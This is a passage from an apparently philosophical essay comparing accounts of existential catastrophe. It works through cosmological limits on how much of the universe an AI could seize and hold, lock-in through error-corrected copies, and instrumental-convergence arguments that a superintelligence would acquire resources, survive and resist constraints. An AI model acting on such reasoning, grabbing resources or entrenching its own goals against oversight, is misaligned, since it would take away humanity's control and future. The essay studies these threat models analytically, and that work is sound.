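Ord had written that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative view, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could otherwise have survived. Her example, "the perfect storm MISTER", is named after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

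The story is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Forged video and targeted propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets collapse, riots spread, governments are too distrusted and divided to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

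More broadly, Kasirzadeh aims to connect researchers in AI ethics with those who study existential risk, since the two groups tend to work apart. Geoffrey Hinton has said that his worries about AI differ from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If harms accumulate as Kasirzadeh describes, work on surveillance or disinformation is also work on existential risk.

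Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have often collapsed without humanity losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, since the world recovered from the pandemic. An argument for permanence would have to explain why the survivors could never rebuild, and in her scenario she describes recovery only as extremely hard and irreversible collapse as a real possibility.

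Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that either process would run so smoothly, because in both accounts almost every feedback makes matters worse and people hardly resist. But English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the loom-breakers did. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

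The historical examples are inconclusive. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate resistance but argue that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it early. National differences would also offer little protection if competition put more cautious countries at a disadvantage. Still, a claim of permanent disempowerment has to hold for every major society for all time, and Jedlička is right that neither paper examines organised opposition closely enough to support that.

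For comparing definitions, it matters more that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh all take their idea of an existential catastrophe from Ord. They disagree with Bostrom about how humanity might lose its potential, and add that the loss might have no obvious date, but they do not offer a different standard for judging where humanity ends up.

### Suffering risk

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is usually defined as a risk of suffering that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far. People who focus on such risks object that "lost potential" describes a terrible future only by how far it falls short of a good one. An empty universe and a universe full of torture both fail to fulfil humanity's potential, but almost everyone would consider the second worse.

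This matters in practice for Bostrom's maxipok rule. Suppose a flourishing future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0 and a future of vast suffering is worth −1,000. One policy has a 2% chance of leading to extinction, another has a 1% chance of leading to vast suffering, and both otherwise lead to a flourishing future. Maxipok favours the second policy because it has a smaller chance of existential catastrophe, but its expected value is 89, compared with 98 for the first.

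A defender of lost potential can reply that the fault is in the rule, not the underlying idea. Expected value already reflects how bad a future is, provided that it can fall below zero. In Greaves's inequality, vast suffering would be a loss many times greater than the loss from extinction. On this view, researchers should report both the size of a loss and whether it passes the threshold.

The reply won't satisfy people who put preventing suffering first, because Greaves's inequality uses extinction as its benchmark. She also says we might want to count only permanent losses, to exclude cases like the sadist's century of torture. From the standpoint of suffering risk, that century would be about as bad as anything could be, and it would make little difference that it ended.

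### Counting only people now alive

All the accounts so far can give weight to people who may never exist. Bostrom, who did most to popularise the idea of lost potential, sets those people aside in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) and asks what would be best for everyone now living. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view. It is appealing because a living person who dies has lost something, whereas it is hard to say who is worse off if a possible person never exists. Voters and governments also give very little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now.

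Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die fairly soon unless medicine improves enormously. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, he estimates that they would live for about 1,400 years. When x is the probability that launching it kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy if

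(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom's more detailed models allow for waiting while safety research makes progress. They often recommend moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

Those limits apply to the probability of extinction. Bostrom says that the highest tolerable probability of a *misaligned* superintelligence is "plausibly as high as 100%" on the same assumptions, because such an AI might not kill everyone. If it were certain to be misaligned but had a 50% chance of leaving people alive and giving them the 1,400 years, life expectancy would be 700 years, far more than 40. This example assumes that the AI would give survivors life-extending medicine, though. If it left them with the 40 years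 they have now, any chance that it would kill them would mean that launching it reduced life expectancy.

Critics quickly noticed that the simple model can favour a launch that kills most people. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that x could stand for the expected fraction of people who die. If a launch killed 97 people out of every 100 and gave the three survivors 1,400 years each, average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42 years. Few people would make that choice on everyone's behalf. Bostrom's later models give less weight to extra years for people who already have many, which favours more caution about launching.

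In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, critics also objected that living people want more than long lives, since they care about their children and about the world continuing after them. If we count those wishes, much of the concern for the long-term future returns as something that present people want. Bostrom answered that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance "all things considered", and that he was isolating one element of a complicated ethical problem. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, was unpersuaded and described the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

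If the eight billion people now alive have 40 years left each, they have about 3 × 10^11 years of life ahead of them. Bostrom's 2013 figure for humanity's future on Earth alone was 10^18 years, about three million times as many. On a person-affecting view, extinction next year would be a disaster on the scale of the smaller figure, and extinction after everyone now alive had died would not count at all.

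### Whose potential?

Other critics object to the lost-potential account on political grounds. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp called the tradition Bostrom founded the "techno-utopian approach". They identified three assumptions in it: that a future with the most advanced technology possible could contain enormous value, that failing to reach that future would be an existential catastrophe, and that people today have a duty to make sure it comes about, if necessary by exceptional means. They allowed that not everyone in the field holds all three.

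Cremer and Kemp argued that this moral outlook is unrepresentative of humanity. Most people have never been asked whether they want their descendants to become digital minds in other galaxies, yet on the techno-utopian view a decision to stay on Earth could count as a catastrophe comparable to extinction. They recommended separating the study of how humanity might die out from the question of which kinds of society would be worth having.

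The philosopher Émile Torres has made a harsher version of the objection, arguing that if the future is valuable enough, almost any harm to people now alive looks small beside it, and someone who believed this could justify terrible things. Torres could point to Bostrom's remark in 2002 that even the worst disasters of the past, though tragic for those affected, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In a 2023 article in *Global Policy*, Hobson and Corry worried that governments might take emergency powers in the name of humanity and use them to benefit whoever was already dominant.

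One reply is that the definition doesn't require anyone to value expansion into space, because V in Greaves's inequality can represent any view about what makes a history of the world good. Someone could choose a view on which a modest and just society on Earth is as good as anything humanity could achieve. On that view, humanity would lose very little if an AI took the distant galaxies. The techno-utopian conclusions come from a particular choice of V, together with the assumption that value adds up across lives.

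This reply answers the complaint about definitions better than the complaint about power. Somebody still has to choose V, and at present a small number of researchers do. The danger also appears in the argument over maxipok, a rule that can recommend an authoritarian world government because the lasting damage is not drastic enough to count. A critic could reasonably say that this is how concern for humanity's potential leads people to accept tyranny. But Torres's objection applies to what people may do to prevent a catastrophe, and we can forbid those means while still accepting that the outcome would be a catastrophe.

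Dropping the notion of potential also has a drawback. Cremer and Kemp could still condemn a permanent dictatorship, but their proposal would place it among questions about good and bad societies, separate from the study of extinction. People who study AI risk would have to consider both subjects, since the same technology could lead to dictatorship or extinction.

### Where the verdicts part

The table shows which futures would be catastrophes on each account. The column for lost potential uses Greaves's expected-value reading and assumes that value adds up across lives. The political critics have no column because they question who should set the standard and don't propose one. Kasirzadeh shares Ord's standard, as do Kulveit and colleagues, so their verdicts belong under lost potential.

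| Future | Extinction only | Lost potential | Permanent disempowerment | Suffering risk | People now alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if it comes soon |
| Dead conversion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if it comes soon |
| Comfortable survivors | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Conscious successors | Depends on whether successors count | Probably not | Depends on whether successors count | No | Only if living people die early |
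| Permanent dictatorship | No | Yes | Disputed, since the rulers are human | Only at a vast scale | Yes, if it comes soon |
| Slow loss of influence | No | Probably | Yes | No | No |
| Vast suffering | No | Yes, and worse than extinction | Yes | Yes | No |

The verdicts in the row for conscious successors depend on whom we include in "humanity". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts the end of *Homo sapiens* as an existential catastrophe because it assumes that humanity's prospects would end too. It adds that anyone who thinks successors could carry on those prospects must define what continuity requires. Ord would include new kinds of moral agent that people give rise to. For someone who cares only about expected value, it is enough that the successors' lives go well, whether or not they are our heirs in any deeper sense. Their lives could go well even if they had killed the people now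 alive, so this view might not reassure people today.

Slow loss of influence is only "probably" a loss of potential because the outcome depends heavily on what the AI systems do with their power. If they keep serving human interests tolerably well, the future might retain most of its expected value even though people could not remove them. If the economy instead drifts towards pointless computation, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the result is much the same as in the case of comfortable survivors.

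The future with vast suffering gives the strangest result in the table. The minds that would suffer do not exist yet, and the people who do exist are comfortable, so a strict concern for people now alive gives no reason to object. Many philosophers who hold person-affecting views would add that it is wrong to create miserable lives, even though there is no duty to create happy ones. Bostrom's 2026 model doesn't need that addition because it excludes digital minds.

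The extinction and lost-potential accounts lead to opposite answers in several rows, but most of those futures are bad for other reasons too. People who count only extinction can still condemn a permanent dictatorship because its subjects are poor and afraid, or vast suffering because of the pain. Almost none of these reasons apply to the future with comfortable survivors. Nobody is killed or goes hungry, and generations of people may live better than anyone does today. The remaining objections are that they are confined to Earth, that they have no say over the AI, and that everything their descendants might have done elsewhere is lost.

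In 2013, Bostrom put the potential for human life at 10^18 years on Earth and at least 10^34 years in the accessible universe. Even if humanity had only a one-in-a-million chance of settling the universe, the expected total beyond Earth would be at least 10^28 years, or ten billion times the total on Earth. If every year of life has the same value, an AI that confined humanity to Earth but let people live there in comfort would destroy more than 99.99% of the value it would destroy by killing everyone.

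Many readers will doubt these sums because it seems absurd that the survival of the entire human race should count for almost nothing. A supporter of the lost-potential account can accept that killing everyone would be a monstrous additional wrong and still insist that the loss of the wider future is far larger. But this conclusion depends on how value grows with resources. If a thriving Earth already provided 60% of all the value humanity could expect, losing the rest of the universe would mean losing only 40% as much value as extinction would, and it would not be an existential catastrophe at either of the thresholds Greaves suggests.

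## Physical calculations: how much of the universe could be taken and held

The expansion of space limits how much of the universe anyone could ever reach, and so how much an AI could take from humanity. Distant galaxies are moving away from us, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, compares them to marks on a stretching rubber band. Gravity holds the Milky Way and 54 neighbouring galaxies together in the Local Group, so distances within that group do not grow. Every other group and cluster is getting further away.

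In 1998, two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The standard model of cosmology attributes this to dark energy, an unidentified property of empty space whose density stays the same as space grows. If that is right, the distances between clusters will eventually double every 12 billion years. A light signal sent today will pass many galaxies at first, but the gaps ahead of it keep widening, so at some point it will stop reaching new ones. Ord calculates that it will never reach galaxies now more than 16.5 billion light years away, a limit cosmologists call the event horizon. *Cosmological horizons* (2025) gives almost the same figure, 16.59 billion light years, with an uncertainty of about 1%.

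Ord calls the region inside the limit the "affectable universe". He estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can observe. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it, and we see them only by light that left them long ago.

Nothing with mass can travel at the speed of light, and the amount of matter a craft can reach falls steeply as its speed drops. A craft that maintains a tenth of the speed of light gets a tenth as far as light would. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, it can reach only a thousandth as much matter.

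### From Mercury to other galaxies

The most detailed account of how anyone might get there is Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They asked what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task without human labour.

The project begins with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which power machines that mine the planet, throw the material into space and turn it into thin mirrors orbiting the Sun. Each batch of mirrors sends more power back to Mercury, so the next batch is larger. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the system turns a third of the sunlight it collects into useful energy, that only a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material, and that each batch takes five years to process and put into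 orbit. On these assumptions, the machines take Mercury apart completely in just over 31 years, and do most of this in the last four. The exact figures matter little because the growth is exponential. The result is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors that captures most of a star's light.

The swarm then powers launchers, such as long magnetic guns, that fire probes at other galaxies. Each probe carries a machine that can build copies of itself from local material. Armstrong and Sandberg settle on 30 grams for this machine, including its AI. They point out that a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak tree, though they keep a 500-tonne design from 1980 as an upper limit. Since the launcher supplies the speed, the probe needs fuel only for stopping, and the type of rocket determines how fast it can travel and still stop.

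| Rocket used for stopping | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Energy given to the probes | Time for the swarm to supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 1.1 × 10^29 joules | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 1.4 × 10^30 joules | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 5.3 × 10^29 joules | 2.3 hours |

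The times allow for losses in the collectors and the launchers. With the 500-tonne machine, they rise to between about 900 and 11,400 years, which is still almost nothing on a cosmic scale. When a probe arrives, it lands on an asteroid or planet, builds its own swarm and sends new probes to the other stars in that galaxy. Two or three generations of probes would reach nearly every star.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the weakest parts of the design. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. They calculate that, on average, one of every 31 probes sent to each of the most distant galaxies would arrive, and they allow 40. The number needed rises exponentially with the amount of dust. If there were ten times as many dangerous grains, the same formula would require about 700 trillion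 probes per galaxy.

The formula also assumes that a coasting probe can fold itself into a cross-section of one square centimetre. That is conceivable for a five-kilogram probe, but a 35-tonne probe would have to be a rod about 18 kilometres long, even if it were solid uranium. The heavier probes would therefore need shielding, which Armstrong and Sandberg mention but leave out of their calculations. They also leave out things that would help, such as braking against the magnetic field of the target galaxy.

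Their calculation is about feasibility. For most of the paper, they suppose that humanity has a "collective burning desire" to settle the universe, and they work out what resources this would require. The same physics would apply to a superintelligence, but we can't learn from calculations of energy or speed whether it would want to settle the universe.

### Counting stars and lives

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10^18 stars, and that probes at 99% could reach about 2 × 10^20. He then assumed that one star in ten has a planet that people could live on or make habitable, and that each planet supports 10^16 lives, his estimate for the Earth. That gives a total of roughly 10^35 lives.

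Artificial habitats in space would raise the total by many orders of magnitude, and computers would raise it much further. Bostrom estimated that if every reachable star had a Dyson swarm powering computers, those computers could perform at least 10^85 operations, enough to run about 10^58 human lives as software. These totals are larger than the ones he gave in 2013, which he presented as minimums.

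Astronomers can estimate the number of stars, but the number of lives also depends on how someone chooses to use them. The same computers could use the same number of operations to simulate 10^58 happy people, 10^58 miserable ones or to run a single enormous calculation. The figures therefore measure how much could be gained or lost, but not the value of any particular use. Counting lives also assumes that the future will consist of separate individuals with lives like ours, which may not be true of minds that can copy or merge themselves.

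Ord's total of 10^21 to 10^23 stars is much higher than Bostrom's, partly because Ord counts everything a light signal could affect, whereas Bostrom counts what slower probes could reach.

Second, the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe. Armstrong and Sandberg assume each probe is launched once and then coasts, so at half the speed of light it gets only about 4 billion light years. Ord imagines a craft that stops along the way and accelerates again. At the same speed, it would get about 8 billion light years and could therefore reach eight times the volume.

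The third reason is uncertainty about what the volume contains. Armstrong and Sandberg count 170 billion bright galaxies in the observable universe, while Ord, using a later survey, counts about 400 billion of all kinds. Bostrom's figures give an average of about 50 billion stars per galaxy. The low end of Ord's range for the number of stars implies the same average, but the high end implies 5 trillion, 20 times the number in the Milky Way. Since most galaxies are smaller than ours, the low end looks more credible.

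### What would be left for humanity

If an AI took everything within reach except the solar system, people would keep one star out of 2 × 10^20, on Bostrom's figure for the fastest probes. If the AI left them the whole Milky Way, with its 250 billion stars, they would have one part in 800 million. That share would be one part in 24 million if nobody could travel faster than half the speed of light, and one part in 4 billion on Ord's lowest count. In each case, the AI would have more than 99.9999% of the reachable stars.

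Yet on Bostrom's assumptions about habitable planets, the Milky Way could support about 2.5 × 10^26 lives, or 25 billion times as many as the Earth alone. As with the comfortable survivors on Earth, how bad it would be to lose the rest of the universe depends on how value grows with resources, which astronomy cannot settle. An AI that left the galaxy to people would give up only one part in 800 million of its own resources.

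Smaller concessions change the share in the same way. A concession of a thousand stars near the Sun would be a thousand times better than the solar system alone, but still only one part in 2 × 10^17 of the total.

### If dark energy is weakening

All these figures assume that dark energy stays constant. Results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a telescope survey that is mapping almost 50 million galaxies, have put that in doubt. In March 2025, the DESI team's analysis of its first three years of data suggested that dark energy is getting weaker.

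Cosmologists disagree about whether dark energy is fading. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, reports that the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans is "very convinced". The team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but George Efstathiou, a cosmologist at Cambridge, says he is even more confident that their interpretation is wrong.

Most later analyses still favour changing dark energy, but less strongly. Physicists measure such evidence in standard deviations, or sigma, and by convention require five to claim a discovery. After another project, the Dark Energy Survey, recalibrated its data on exploding stars, the preference for changing dark energy fell to 3.2 sigma. *Study of dynamical dark energy* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) found between 2.1 and 3.7 sigma, depending on the stars and formula used. *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear*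 (Mukherjee and More, 2026) left out data on radiation from the early universe and still found 2.4 sigma. *Supernovae Unite* (Tucker, 2026), which uses the largest combined sample of exploding stars, reports 2.5 or 3.1 sigma by two standard methods, but only a weak preference by a third.

None of this means that the acceleration has stopped. A team at Yonsei University in Seoul suggested in 2025 that it had, but Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) rejects that conclusion. The event horizon depends on what dark energy will do over the next tens of billions of years, which observations of the past cannot directly show.

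Ord explains what is at stake with a quantity called w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. If dark energy is constant, w is exactly −1. Any lasting value between −1 and −1/3 still leads to accelerating expansion and a finite number of reachable galaxies. Above −1/3, the limit disappears, and a probe could in principle keep reaching new galaxies for ever. (Below −1, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms.)

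In Tucker's best fit, w is about −0.86 today and rising. If the formula continued to hold, w would pass −1/3 when distances between galaxies were about 1.9 times what they are now. But cosmologists designed the formula to summarise the past, and there is no particular reason to expect it to hold in the future.

Dark energy could also become negative, in which case the expansion would reverse and the universe would collapse. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted one simple model to the data and found a 93.8% probability of eventual collapse. That number depends heavily on the model and its starting assumptions. The best fit lies in the remaining 6.2%, where the universe doesn't collapse, and it requires an extraordinarily precise starting condition that nobody has explained. Gialamas gives no date for the collapse, but *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025), using a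 different model, puts it at 33.3 billion years after the Big Bang, or about 19.5 billion years from now.

The best available estimate of the reachable distance is 16.5 billion light years if dark energy is constant, but nobody can yet say with confidence what the distance would be if it isn't. Fading dark energy would put more galaxies within reach. If the universe collapsed in 20 billion years, there would still be time to reach a vast number of galaxies, but not to carry out any plan that needed trillions of years.

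### Holding on for billions of years

An AI wouldn't need to keep its territory for ever to deprive humanity of it. If people survived on Earth and the AI eventually broke down everywhere, leaving most of the stars unused, the survivors could set out themselves, but some galaxies would have moved out of reach while they waited. Ord estimates that about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies would be lost after a million years, 20% after a billion and 80% after 10 billion. After 150 billion years, only the Local Group would be left.

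The loss would therefore be nearly total only if the AI used up what it took before it failed, or stayed in control for billions of years, more than a million times longer than any human institution has lasted.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a person can. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AGI would make it feasible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly and to build institutions that pursue them for millions, and "plausibly trillions", of years. They don't claim that this is likely to happen.

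The argument starts with the fact that digital information can be copied exactly. A digital mind could be stored in many places, with each copy regularly checked against the others. People, by contrast, age and die, and their successors never hold quite the same beliefs.

Suppose a mind takes up 100 terabytes, which is Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate for the connections in a human brain, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year. A single copy would pick up hundreds of millions of errors a year. With 11 copies and a yearly repair that resets each bit to the value most copies hold, an error survives only if at least six copies of the same bit flip in the same year. On average, the first such error would appear after more than 10^18 (a million trillion) years.

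The calculation works only if the copies fail independently. A design flaw, a mistaken update or a hostile program could damage all 11 at once, and the majority vote would then preserve the error. Perfect storage also doesn't guarantee consistent behaviour, because an old goal has to be applied to situations nobody foresaw when it was written. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could wake an unaltered copy of the original mind and consult it. That would prevent gradual drift from the original judgement, but not mistakes the original mind would have made anyway.

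History offers examples on both sides. The First Emperor of China unified the country in 221 BC, suppressed rival schools of thought and expected his dynasty to last for ten thousand generations. It collapsed in rebellion about three years after his death. The Nazis claimed their Reich would last a thousand years, but it lasted 12 years. By contrast, Confucianism became the official doctrine of the Han dynasty in the second century BC, and candidates for office in China sat examinations on its classics until 1905, though scholars reinterpreted those classics many times.

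Several of the things that ended or altered these systems would not affect a superintelligence. It need not die, depend on soldiers who might refuse orders, or leave its doctrine to a new generation of scholars. But extrapolating from two thousand years to a billion is a leap by a factor of 500,000, and an unfamiliar kind of institution may fail in ways not seen before. Holden Karnofsky, who had made lock-in part of his case that this could be the most important century in history, admitted in *Weak point in “most important century”* that his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy".

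### Control without communication

Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, shows that if a civilisation expands at more than about 26% of the speed of light, signals from most of the space it finally occupies can never reach home. Anything that travels more than 8.2 billion light years from Earth can't return or report back, even at the speed of light. That distance is half the radius of the affectable universe, so a sphere of that size contains only an eighth of its volume.

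No central authority could govern such a civilisation, so every probe would have to carry the whole goal and apply it without further instructions. Armstrong and Sandberg note that if only two launches separate the home star from its furthest colony, there are few opportunities for the goal to change. In older models of settlement, ships hop from one star to the next, and each of the many stops gives faster and greedier colonies a chance to outcompete the rest.

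Copies of the same AI could still fight each other if each wants to maximise its own reward signal, because they would be competing for the same energy. Copies that all want as many paperclips as possible in the universe would share an aim. Ord also warns that wars and ideologies can spread between distant settlements as long as they can still reach one another.

That danger ends after about 150 billion years, when each group of galaxies will be isolated and a rebellion or disaster in one can't affect the others. Natural disasters such as exploding stars, which are a serious threat to a civilisation with one sun, wouldn't seriously threaten one with billions. Isolation would make the whole arrangement harder to overturn, but it would also prevent other colonies from correcting one that had gone wrong. If a colony's goals drifted towards something better, the benefit would stay inside that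 colony.

The communication limit has an odd consequence for the AI in Bostrom's original example, which wants the answer to one mathematical question. Computers in the outer seven eighths of the affectable universe could never send their results back. Even the nearer galaxies might contribute little. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling, so a patient computer can do far more with the same fuel. Ord estimates that a single galaxy computing 500 billion years from now might match a billion galaxies that had to report before they became isolated. (Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel have questioned whether waiting would really help.)

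Much of the universe might therefore be useless to this AI as computing hardware, though it might still want distant galaxies for other reasons, such as keeping rivals away. An AI that wanted paperclips would not face this limit, because it would value paperclips wherever they were.

### Other civilisations

The calculations so far have assumed that there are no other civilisations. Armstrong and Sandberg also calculated how many galaxies other civilisations could have reached us from. The number is 2.6 million if they set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million if they set out five billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light. Astronomers have seen no sign of any such civilisation.

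We may see no alien civilisations because intelligent life is extremely rare, in which case the reachable universe may be unclaimed. Another possible explanation is that travel between galaxies is much harder than the calculations suggest. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that such an obstacle would have to defeat every species with every technology. That is a reasonable answer if there have been many civilisations, but if there have been very few, the fact that we see none is little evidence about whether the journey is possible.

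The economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues offered a different explanation in 2021 with their model of "grabby aliens". These are civilisations that expand quickly, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there. The model has three parameters. The first is how steeply the chance of advanced life rises over time, which they estimated from the number of difficult evolutionary steps in Earth's history. The second is how common grabby civilisations are, which they estimated by assuming that our own date is typical of the dates at which such civilisations appear. The third is how fast they expand, which must be high because otherwise we would probably see them.

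If life has to pass through many difficult steps, most civilisations should appear long after ours. *Optimistic resolution of the Fermi paradox*, a forum post about a model of this kind, says humanity would be surprisingly early, among the first 1% or less. Hanson explains this by proposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so a species like ours could only have appeared before they did. The post gives a more cheerful reason why no aliens have reached us, which is that few civilisations have had time to do so if advanced life was very rare until recently.

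Hanson and colleagues estimated that grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If humanity expanded, it would meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. These estimates rest on one known example of intelligent life and on the assumption that its timing is typical, so they could easily be wrong. If they are roughly right, an AI from Earth would get between 1/200,000 and 1/700 of the 20 billion galaxies in Ord's count.

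The loss to humanity would shrink by the same factor, because a human civilisation would have met the same neighbours. An AI that left people only the solar system would still have taken almost everything they could have had. Leaving them the Milky Way would give them somewhat more, but still at most about one galaxy in 100,000.

Other expanding civilisations would also make permanence harder to guarantee. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, finds that almost any plausible sighting of one means that it will eventually block part of our expansion, even if it is extremely far away. Travelling faster helps only up to a point. There might also be little warning. Ord shows that a civilisation approaching at half the speed of light becomes visible only when it has covered half the distance, and one moving at nearly the speed of light would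 arrive almost as soon as anyone saw it.

No one knows whether the two sides would fight, trade or leave each other alone at such a border. An AI that had easily held its territory for a billion years could lose it to a stronger neighbour, and error correction would not prevent that. Humanity would not necessarily get anything back, because the galaxies would then belong to the neighbour.

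## Arguments and theorems: would a superintelligence take everything?

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has an obvious reason to launch probes like Armstrong and Sandberg's, because every star system contains material to make more. Bostrom argued that an AI might take everything it could reach even if it wanted only ten paperclips.

*Superintelligence 12* summarises the argument that an AI that seems to have made its ten paperclips can always do better by making more certain of it than by stopping. Suppose the AI gives a utility of 1 to any outcome with at least ten paperclips and 0 to any other. If e is the probability that it has failed, stopping has an expected utility of 1 − e. If using some spare resource would reduce that probability to e′, doing so has an expected utility of 1 − e′, which is higher by e − e′.

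For example, the AI might see a one-in-a-million chance that its count is wrong, and be able to turn an asteroid into cameras and computers for recounting the paperclips. If the recount reduced that chance to one in ten million, the gain would be 0.0000009. A person would think this a ridiculous reason to use an asteroid, but the AI would do it because it has no other use for the asteroid.

The AI will keep taking resources forever only if two further conditions hold. First, its doubt must never reach zero, which is plausible because its sensors or memory could always be wrong. Second, taking a resource must not create more doubt than it removes. If seizing the asteroid might start a war in which the paperclips are destroyed, the AI would do better to leave it alone. The argument therefore applies mainly to an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, which can take resources safely.

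### Ways of making it stop

One remedy is to have the AI accept a result that is good enough. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) traces this idea to Herbert Simon, who suggested in 1956 that an agent could carry out any plan whose expected utility passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.99, our AI could stop at once. But conquering the galaxy would also pass the threshold, so the outcome may depend on which plan the AI thinks of first. The paper adds that one sure way to pass the threshold is to build a second, powerful AI that does maximise.

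Another remedy is to charge the AI for resources. Suppose that r units of resources reduce its doubt to 0.01/r, and that each unit costs it a millionth of a unit of utility. Its expected utility is then

1 − 0.01/r − 0.000001r

which is highest when r is 100. The AI uses 100 units and stops. The difficulty is in deciding what counts as using a resource, because an AI could persuade a company to do the counting, or build another machine that has no such charge. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 12*, one participant proposed a limit on energy that would "(somehow)" cover all activity under the AI's control. Another replied that Bostrom considers very similar proposals and concludes that the AI would still be extremely hard to constrain.

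A short time horizon would also make large investments less attractive. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology would only delay the delivery. An AI might instead discount the future gradually, caring 10% less about each year than about the year before. Results a thousand years away would then have a weight of about 2 × 10^−46, so the AI would have no interest in distant galaxies. It could still have reason to use the solar system, because Armstrong and Sandberg's machines take Mercury apart in 31 years, and results 31 years away would have a weight of about 4%. Such an AI might ruin the Earth and leave the stars unused, but humans couldn't use them either if none survived.

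Risk aversion makes no difference to the ten-paperclip AI, since it cares about only two outcomes and prefers whatever makes the better one more likely. But risk aversion can restrain an AI that wants many paperclips and values each extra one less. Suppose its utility is the number of zeros in its total, so that a million paperclips have a utility of 6. If an attempt at conquest has a 10% chance of yielding 10^30 paperclips and a 90% chance of leaving the AI with one, its expected utility is 3, and the AI would rather have the million. If the chance of success were 99%, the expected utility would be 29.7 and the AI would make the attempt. This kind of caution is therefore much less likely to restrain an AI that is almost certain to succeed.

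Choosing a goal that needs few resources doesn't help much by itself. Making ten paperclips is already such a goal, and the trouble comes from the AI's doubt about whether it has succeeded. One participant in the online discussion suggested telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing that would stop the world going on as usual, reasoning that an AI able to understand the first half could understand the second. That may be so, but an AI can understand an instruction without having it as a goal.

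### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom's general claim applies to many goals besides making paperclips. An agent whose only goal is to fetch coffee, for example, still has a reason to survive, because it can't fetch coffee if it is shut down. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would develop the same "basic drives", and Bostrom refined this into the instrumental convergence thesis. His list of means that would serve a wide range of goals includes surviving, acquiring resources, keeping the same goals, thinking better and developing better technology.

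The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He pointed out that being intelligent is different from wanting something. Bostrom can agree, because on his view an AI could seek power without wanting it for its own sake, just as people who dislike driving still buy cars.

Goal preservation is less secure than some other items on the list. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because once it has abandoned a goal, it isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. If they are right, a superintelligence might not bother with the elaborate error correction that could preserve its values for billions of years.

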